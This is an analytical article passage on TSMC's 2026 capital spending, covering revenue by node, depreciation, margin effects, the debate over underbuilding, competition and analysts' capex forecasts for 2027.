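Wei was talking about fabs that TSMC was starting to pay for in 2026. Fabs it had paid for in earlier years were still increasing their output. The table below estimates each node's contribution to growth by applying its share of wafer revenue to total revenue. The estimates are rough because total revenue also includes packaging and other services.

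| Node | Q4 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | about zero | $3.7 billion | +$3.7 billion |
| N3 | $9.4 billion | $15.4 billion | +$6.0 billion |
| N5 | $11.8 billion | $13.1 billion | +$1.3 billion |
| N7 | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion | none |
| Older nodes | $7.8 billion | $9.8 billion | +$2.0 billion |
| Total | $33.7 billion | $46.7 billion | +$13.0 billion |

N2's share of wafer revenue jumped to 8% in the third quarter, accounting for more than a quarter of the growth since the end of 2025. TSMC paid for the first N2 fabs, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, mostly from its budgets for 2025 and earlier. N3 contributed considerably more to that growth than N2, although it was nearly four years old and TSMC's new N3 fabs had not opened. N5 revenue also grew, even though TSMC was converting N5 tools to make N3 wafers.

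Part of the explanation is that TSMC earned more per wafer. Simpson estimated in January that its average wafer price had risen by around 20% in each of the previous two years, through a combination of higher prices and a shift toward newer nodes. If that happened again in 2026, TSMC would need only 20% more wafers to increase its revenue by 44%:

$$\frac{1.44}{1.20} = 1.20$$

That would be about 18 million wafers, up from the 15 million TSMC shipped in 2025. TSMC already had capacity for more than 17 million that year, so idle capacity could have supplied two-thirds or more of the increase. But some of that idle capacity was at old nodes where demand was weak, so output at the newest nodes must also have grown in other ways.

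By October, TSMC expected $17 billion more revenue for the year than its January growth forecast had implied. No fab that it began in 2026 could have supplied that difference. Either its existing fabs could produce more than management thought in January, or management was being cautious. Probably both are true, since Wei said on the January call that "we used to be conservative".

### Getting more from existing fabs

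Wei said in January that TSMC would focus on productivity in 2026 and 2027 while it waited for the new fabs. A fab's output depends on how many hours its tools run and how many wafers they process per hour. To raise output, engineers can shorten maintenance, run fewer test wafers, or reorder the queues so that the slowest tools are never idle. Improving yield also produces more good chips from the same number of wafers.

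Wei credited AI with an improvement of 1% or 2%, which he called "free". At 15 million wafers a year, a 1% improvement would give TSMC another 150,000 wafers, as many as a fab with a capacity of 12,500 a month could make in a year, without the cost of building one.

TSMC can also shift capacity between nodes. Many steps are similar at N7, N5 and N3, so a tool with spare time at one node can sometimes do work for another. Converting N5 capacity to N3 is fastest where both nodes use the same machines. N3 also has more steps, so the same tools produce fewer wafers. If each N3 wafer needed 20% more tool time, tools that made 12,000 N5 wafers a month would make 10,000 N3 wafers.

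All these methods have limits. A tool can't run more than 24 hours a day, and TSMC can convert an N5 tool only once. N5 still brings in 28% of wafer revenue, so TSMC can't convert many of its tools without leaving the customers who use that node short of supply. Wei expected supply to remain very tight through 2027, which suggests he didn't think productivity and conversion would be enough.

### When new spending works sooner

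The two-to-three-year rule applies to fabs built from scratch. A tool installed in a finished cleanroom, next to a working line, skips the longest stages and may be useful within months of delivery.

N2-family capacity can more than double in 2027, as Wei expects, only if the extra tools go into buildings that were already standing or well advanced in 2026. Some of the 2026 budget must therefore have gone on such tools, and much of the 2026 money for N2 should produce wafers in 2027. That may still add only "a little bit" to the company's total output, because N2 started from a small base, but it matters to customers waiting for N2 chips.

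The new N3 fabs in Tainan are another apparent exception. TSMC plans to start volume production at the first fab less than 15 months after announcing it, and at the second about 15 to 20 months after. The first schedule looks too short to cover every stage, so TSMC had probably begun the building, or had suitable space available, before it announced what the fab would make.

On the April call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked whether TSMC would build more cleanroom space in advance, since a shortage of it seemed to be holding back new capacity. Wei said TSMC was speeding up both cleanrooms and tool purchases. There is a good case for building the cleanroom early. For a $10 billion fab, the building might cost $2 billion to $3 billion. TSMC could build it first and hold off on spending the other $7 billion or $8 billion until it was surer of demand. It would then be about a year from first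 output, provided toolmakers could deliver quickly. If demand disappointed, TSMC would have an empty building, which costs much less than a full set of idle tools.

Old fabs, such as the two TSMC is winding down, can also provide space. Arthur Lai of Macquarie asked in January about local news reports that TSMC was converting older fabs to advanced packaging, but Wei didn't confirm them.

Packaging lines are generally quicker to set up than wafer fabs. The wiring in a package is much coarser than the circuits on a chip, so packaging needs fewer steps and a less strict cleanroom, and a company can often fit a line into an existing building. A line might start running about a year after TSMC orders the tools. It will increase the supply of accelerators right away only if processor chips and memory are already available to package, so the benefit of spending on packaging still depends on the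 slower spending on wafer fabs.

### The delay in TSMC's accounts

TSMC pays for a fab years before the fab earns anything. If the company wanted a return of 10% a year, each dollar it spent in 2026 on a fab that opened in 2028 would have to be worth $1.21 by opening day. Every further year of delay would add another 10%. This cost never appears as a separate item in the accounts. The delay at first makes reported profits look better, because depreciation has not yet begun.

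In January, Huang forecast that TSMC's depreciation would rise by a high-teens percentage in 2026, mainly because of N2. An 18% increase would take depreciation from NT$680 billion to about NT$800 billion, or $25 billion. Revenue was growing more than twice as fast, so depreciation would fall from 18% of revenue to about 14%. The July increase in the 2026 budget probably changed this year's depreciation only slightly, because much of the extra money went into plant that was not yet running.

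Depreciation on the 2026 spending will come later. If TSMC spends $62 billion, the middle of its raised range, and three-quarters goes on tools and the rest on buildings, its depreciation periods imply an annual charge of about $10.6 billion for the first five years after everything is in use. That would be nearly half of the company's total depreciation in 2025. Some older tools will be fully depreciated by then, so total depreciation won't rise by the full amount.

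N2 had already reached this point in 2026. When a node is new, the fab has to spread the depreciation on its tools over few wafers. In a hypothetical case, a set of tools with $2 billion of yearly depreciation adds about $8,300 to the cost of each wafer at 20,000 wafers a month, but about $33,000 at a quarter of that output. This example exaggerates the problem somewhat because TSMC installs tools in batches. Low early yields raise the cost of each good chip further, since the good chips also have to cover the cost of the bad ones.

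Huang first expected N2 to lower TSMC's gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points over the whole of 2026. In July he forecast 3 to 4 points for the second half. Because the second half should bring in about 57% of the year's revenue, that equals 1.7 to 2.3 points over the year, which is about what he had first expected or slightly better.

Gross margin fell from 67.7% in the second quarter to 66.4% in the third, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) also attributed to higher N2 shipments. If N2 brought in 8% of revenue and lowered the total margin by 3 to 4 points, its own gross margin would have been between 20% and 32%, compared with about 70% for everything else. Strong demand and cost savings offset part of N2's effect, so the total margin fell by only 1.3 points.

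For the fourth quarter, Huang forecast a further decline to around 66%, because of N2 and the overseas fabs. N2's effect should fade as output and yields rise, but this can take a long time. By Huang's forecast, N3 needed about four years to reach the company's average margin.

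## From $56 billion to $64 billion, and the charge of building too little

TSMC kept its budget of $52 billion to $56 billion for six months. On the April call, Huang said capex would be toward the high end of the range. In July he raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion, and he kept it there in October. The midpoint rose by $8 billion, or 15%. TSMC also raised its revenue forecast on every call.

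| Call | Capex budget | Forecast revenue growth | Implied revenue | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $52–56 billion | close to 30% | $159 billion | 33–35% |
| April | toward $56 billion | above 30% | above $159 billion | up to 35% |
| July | $60–64 billion | slightly above 40% | about $171 billion | 35–37% |
| October | $60–64 billion | about 44% | $176 billion | 34–36% |

Wei attributed the April change to strong demand and TSMC's efforts to get tools delivered earlier. Some of that increase may therefore have been spending that TSMC moved up from 2027.

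On TSMC's July call, Felix Pan of KGI Securities asked what had changed since January. Wei said that demand had kept increasing, with customers pressing TSMC to add capacity, and that tools had become more expensive. TSMC did not say how much of the $8 billion came from each. If tools made up three-quarters of the original budget, or about $40 billion, a 10% price increase would add $4 billion, and prices would have had to rise by about 20% to explain the whole revision. Higher demand therefore probably accounts for a good part of it.

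Morningstar attributed the July increase to cloud providers raising their own budgets for 2027. That can explain only part of the increase, because the extra spending could help cloud providers that soon only if it went to tools for buildings that are already finished or nearly finished.

### Spending through September

TSMC spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third, for a total of $40.6 billion. This was almost as much as in the whole of 2025, but it left a lot for the fourth quarter:

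$$\$60 - \$40.6 = \$19.4\text{ billion} \qquad\qquad \$64 - \$40.6 = \$23.4\text{ billion}$$

TSMC would have to spend 24% more than in the second quarter to reach the bottom of its range, and 49% more to reach the top. At the average pace of the first three quarters, it would finish the year at $54.1 billion, almost exactly the middle of the January range. Its payments did not yet reflect the July increase.

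A very large fourth quarter is possible, because payments follow invoices and TSMC was moving tools into its second Arizona fab at the time. It would need to spend 32% to 37% of the 2026 total in that quarter, up from 28% in 2025. TSMC fell short in 2022, when late tool deliveries held back about $2 billion of spending.

TSMC had enough money to build more. Its operations generated about NT$2.4 trillion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly twice its capex. Its cash and marketable securities grew from $98 billion at the end of 2025 to $126 billion in September, according to AlphaSense.

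The November news shows no sign of underspending, though none of it measures capex directly. EconoTimes reported that TSMC's October sales were a record NT$587 billion, up 59.7% from a year earlier. That is about 35% of the revenue TSMC forecast for the quarter, so sales were slightly ahead of plan. On 12 November, Bank of America still expected capex of $62 billion for the year, according to 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速*. TSMC would have to spend $21.4 billion in the fourth quarter to meet that forecast.

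TSMC's board also approved another $40.9 billion in November, 2.7 times as much as at its November 2025 meeting. The money is for use over several years:

| Purpose | Amount approved in November |
|---|---|
| Tools for advanced nodes | $19.4 billion |
| Property and capitalized leases | $10.8 billion |
| Equipment for research and recurring needs in 2027 | $6.1 billion |
| Advanced packaging, older nodes and specialty technologies | $4.6 billion |

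Advanced-node tools make up 48% of the total. Bank of America puts the share at 56%, the highest since 2022. The two figures agree if the bank excluded spending on research and recurring needs.

The board had approved $29.4 billion in August, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC approves US$29.44 billion capital budget for expansion* (2026). That month, Bank of America calculated that buildings and cleanrooms had taken 35% of the money approved over the previous twelve months, down from an average of 47% in 2024 and 2025. 謝 (2026), in *台積電 2027 年資本支出可能上看 850 億美元，美銀維持買進、目標價 3,100 元*, reads this as a shift from building fabs to equipping them. If so, large bills for tools should follow, but the approvals don't show whether those bills will arrive before the end of December.

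### Revenue growth and capex growth

In April, Sunny Lin of UBS asked how revenue growth would compare with capex growth over the coming years. Huang answered that if TSMC did its job right, revenue would continue to grow faster than capex "in the next several years". He did not expect a sudden surge in capital intensity.

On October's figures, revenue will grow about 44% in 2026, while capex will grow 47% to 56%. Revenue would grow faster than capex only if TSMC spent less than about $58.9 billion, which is below the bottom of its range. The April figures also suggested that capex would grow faster, since capex of $56 billion would have been a 37% increase on 2025 and TSMC was forecasting revenue growth of only "above 30%".

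Huang was talking about several years, so a single year doesn't prove him wrong. Whether revenue grows faster than capex also depends on the starting year. From 2022 to 2026, revenue will have grown about 130% and capex 65% to 76%. But 2022 was a peak year for capex. Measured from 2024, revenue will have grown about 95% and capex 101% to 115%.

He has been right about capital intensity so far. At 34% to 36% in 2026, it would be only slightly above 2025's 33.4% and far below 2021's 53%. TSMC could therefore have spent considerably more in 2026 without returning to the capital intensity of its last big expansion. This is partly why analysts were asking whether it was spending enough.

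### The case that TSMC is building too little

The main fear in January had been empty fabs, but by July several analysts were more worried about the shortage of chips. Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said he and his colleagues assumed that demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei gave no number but called the shortfall "a very big gap".

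N3 and N2 together brought in about $19 billion in the third quarter. If TSMC could have sold 30% to 50% more at the same prices, its revenue that quarter would have been $6 billion to $10 billion higher. This probably overstates the loss, because many customers will wait and buy later, and some couldn't have used more processor chips without more memory and packaging.

Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan said that a long shortage is undesirable for a market leader, and asked whether TSMC considered competitive pressure when it planned capacity. Customers who can't get wafers from TSMC have a reason to pay a rival while it improves its manufacturing. They might accept lower yields or a difficult redesign that they would refuse if TSMC had spare capacity.

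The argument for building more also rests on the difference between the profit from a full fab and the cost of an empty one. Suppose a $10 billion fab would bring in $7 billion a year when full, which is roughly TSMC's revenue growth per dollar of capex since 2022. Materials, wages and power might cost $1.5 billion, leaving $5.5 billion. Depreciation would be about $1.8 billion a year whether or not the fab had orders. If the fab is either full or empty, the chance of filling it that TSMC needs to break even is

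$$\frac{\$1.8\text{ billion}}{\$5.5\text{ billion}} \approx 33\%$$

On this basis TSMC should build even if the fab is more likely to stand empty than to fill. But shareholders also want a return on the $10 billion. At 10% a year, that adds $1 billion to the annual cost and raises the required chance of filling the fab to 51%. An empty fab could also force TSMC to lower prices at its other fabs, which would raise the required chance further. The case for building more is therefore strong if TSMC is fairly confident of demand, but the high margin on a full fab isn't enough by itself to justify building.

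### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

Some of TSMC's customers were already looking for other suppliers. In April, Hariharan mentioned that Tesla had signed deals with Samsung and suggested that tight capacity was the main reason customers turned to rivals. Wei replied that Tesla was still a customer and that TSMC was building new fabs as fast as it could. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was also planning a plant called Terafab, though TSMC has since discussed running part of it.

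Charles Shi of Needham raised the case of Nvidia's LPU, a type of chip for running AI models that Samsung makes. He said investors saw it as the Samsung foundry's first real success in AI. But he also noted that Nvidia got the LPU through an acquisition and that it was at Samsung for historical reasons. The LPU is therefore weak evidence that a shortage at TSMC drove the work away. Wei said TSMC was working with the customer on the next generation.

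Intel's opening was in packaging, where its EMIB method connects chips through small silicon bridges set into the substrate. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley said in April that some customers were considering it for very large packages. Wei welcomed the extra capacity, but in July Haas Liu of Bank of America asked whether packaging could also help Intel win wafer business. Wei replied that the two businesses were different, since otherwise the packaging company ASE would also have become a rival in wafers. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because Intel, unlike ASE, already has advanced wafer fabs to offer its packaging customers.

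None of this had hurt TSMC's market share by the second quarter of 2026, when it reached a record. But customers take years to move a product to another manufacturer, so a decision to leave would reduce TSMC's share only long afterward.

TSMC is also spending on a scale that its rivals will find hard to match. In December 2024, the US Commerce Department put Samsung's planned investment in Texas at more than $37 billion over several years. TSMC spent $40.6 billion worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. Comparing TSMC's capex with Samsung's or Intel's total would be misleading, since Samsung also builds memory fabs and Intel makes many chips for its own products.

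Chan worried that the rivals could find the money anyway. Samsung was making huge profits from memory, and Intel had the support of the US government. Wei answered that money was "nice to have" but that technology, manufacturing and customer trust mattered more. TSMC's rivals had struggled with manufacturing before AI demand took off, which supports his point, but a struggling foundry needs customers' orders and engineering help to improve.

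### TSMC's reply

Wei's main defense was that customers' forecasts can't simply be added up. He believed each customer was honest, but said in July that "all the truth together is not a truth".

Suppose three cloud providers compete in a market that will need 10 million accelerators. If each expects to win half of that market and orders 5 million accordingly, TSMC will receive orders for 15 million and would build 50% too much if it met them all. The gap that Sanders described could therefore consist partly, or in an extreme case entirely, of demand that several customers each expect to win.

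TSMC's prices also affect the size of the gap, since some of the unmet demand exists only at current prices. When memory became scarce, its makers earned gross margins as high as 86%, and Wei joked that he was jealous. TSMC could have reduced the queue for its wafers by charging much more, but Wei said customers could not survive a price increase of four or five times, and that he wanted them to succeed. This may well be wise, since a customer who feels exploited has another reason to help Samsung or Intel.

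TSMC has done more of its own checking since January, when Wei relied largely on what cloud providers showed him. In July he said the company was checking the progress of AI data centers, including their buildings and server racks, to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October it was sending its own staff to check construction and power supply at American sites, according to the transcript in 张. Wei said the results were good so far and the cloud providers were well prepared.

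A half-built data center is better evidence of demand than a customer's forecast, because it is expensive to fake and hard to cancel. But the sites TSMC can inspect now will mostly need chips in the next year or two, while the new fabs will add most of their output in 2028 and later. Inspectors also can't tell whether customers will pay enough for AI to justify the next round of data centers.

Wei expected demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, though he wasn't sure whether it would dip along the way. Management has become more optimistic about AI accelerators but has barely changed its published forecast. In January, management predicted annual growth in the mid-to-high fifties percent through 2029. Wei said in July that growth was now stronger than that but gave no new number, and in October TSMC still used the old range while calling a higher result likely.

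The last part of the reply was that customers can't leave quickly. Wei said in July that changing foundry takes about five years in all, because a chip designer has to learn the new process, make test chips, and wait for capacity.

Customers are slow to switch foundries, which protects TSMC's sales in the near term but makes the damage from a shortage last longer. A customer that starts designing for Samsung in 2026 because TSMC is full will probably still be using Samsung when TSMC has capacity to spare. TSMC could then lose orders around 2030, just when it needs them to fill all its new fabs.

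Wei has changed what he says about how much competition matters. In April, asked whether TSMC might spend more to keep customers from leaving, he said it planned capacity to meet their demand and not because of competitors. In July he told Hariharan that TSMC considered the competition every time it thought about business. In October he said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

Deutsche Bank considered the October remark the most important news of the call, according to 金融界's *德银点评台积电(TSM.US)财报* (2026). The bank took it to mean that TSMC would leave Samsung and Intel very little business, and that capex would rise sharply again in 2027 and 2028. It may be right about capex, but the remark is weak evidence of a new policy. Wei had already said "we don't leave any business on the table" in April, when TSMC planned to spend no more than $56 billion.

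### Whether tools limit faster building

Even if TSMC wanted to build faster, it would still need the tools. The best-known possible bottleneck is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only ASML makes the machines.

On the July call, Chan said ASML had announced the day before that it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028. He asked whether rivals might take more of the delivery slots. Wei talked about technology and trust but did not address ASML. If most of the extra machines don't arrive until 2028, TSMC can get many more before then only if ASML makes better use of its existing factories or other chipmakers take fewer.

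It is hard to tell from TSMC's statements how serious this is. In April Wei said he was "very happy" with suppliers' support, but by October Huang called tool supply tight. Capex fell from $15.7 billion in the second quarter to $13.8 billion in the third, which could be because deliveries were late, but could equally be because of when invoices came due.

Lithography may not have been the tightest constraint either. In July, Wei specifically described only one type of equipment as scarce, which was testers. Hariharan had pointed to a lack of cleanroom space in April, and an extra EUV machine is useless without a finished cleanroom. Lithography also accounts for only about a fifth of a fab's cost, so a delay in other tools could hold up a production line too.

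A shortage of tools would weaken the charge that TSMC spent too little in 2026. If suppliers were already delivering all they could, a bigger budget would mostly have raised prices. But a shortage would not excuse TSMC's earlier decision to keep capex flat in 2024, when AI demand was already growing. Larger orders then would have given toolmakers a reason to expand sooner.

### Forecasts for 2027

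TSMC has not given a budget for 2027 and said in October that it was too early to do so. In July, Huang said capex over the next three years would be "even more significantly higher" than the $101 billion of the previous three.

Analysts have been raising their estimates of TSMC's capital spending. Citi expected $81 billion in 2027 and $90 billion in 2028, according to 金融界's *花旗预计台积电到2027年营收增幅或保持四成以上，明年AI相关营收增长或接近翻倍* (2026). The table compares the 2027 forecasts with $62 billion, the middle of TSMC's 2026 range.

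| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | 2027 capex | Increase over $62 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Bank of America | $78 billion | 26% |
| August | average cited by Bank of America | $75 billion | 21% |
| 8 October | Citi | $81 billion | 31% |
| Mid-October | Goldman Sachs | $85 billion | 37% |
| Mid-October | UBS | $90 billion | 45% |
| Mid-October | average of a Bloomberg survey | $75 billion | 21% |
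| 20 October | Deutsche Bank | $84 billion | 35% |
| 12 November | Bank of America | $83 billion | 34% |
| 12 November | average cited by Bank of America | about $80 billion | 29% |

Even the lowest of these would be another record. If TSMC spent $62 billion in 2026 and Citi was right about the next two years, the three-year total would be $233 billion, $33 billion more than Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs had suggested in January.

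The forecasts are not fully independent, because the analysts hear the same calls and see the same board approvals. Bank of America relies heavily on the approvals. In August, citing 99% growth in approvals from the year before, it concluded that 2027 capex could reach $80 billion to $85 billion, above its own main forecast. After the November meeting, the year's approvals were up 116%, and the bank raised the top of that range to $90 billion.

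Board approvals are useful evidence because they come before spending. But they don't fix the year in which TSMC pays, and more expensive tools raise the approved amounts without adding capacity. TSMC can also slow its spending after the board approves the money, as it did with its capex plan in 2022.

Whether this spending would be a burden depends on revenue. Citi expected revenue growth to stay above 40% in 2027. At 40%, revenue would be about $246 billion and Citi's forecast would bring capex back to 33% of revenue, so Huang's April statement would hold for that year. If revenue grew only 20%, to about $211 billion, the same capex would be 38% of revenue, and UBS's $90 billion would be 43%.

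The 2027 figure also depends on how much TSMC spends in 2026. If tools arrive late and it spends only $57 billion, the remaining $3 billion to $7 billion will probably move into 2027. The 2027 increase would then look larger, although TSMC would be buying the same tools it had already planned.
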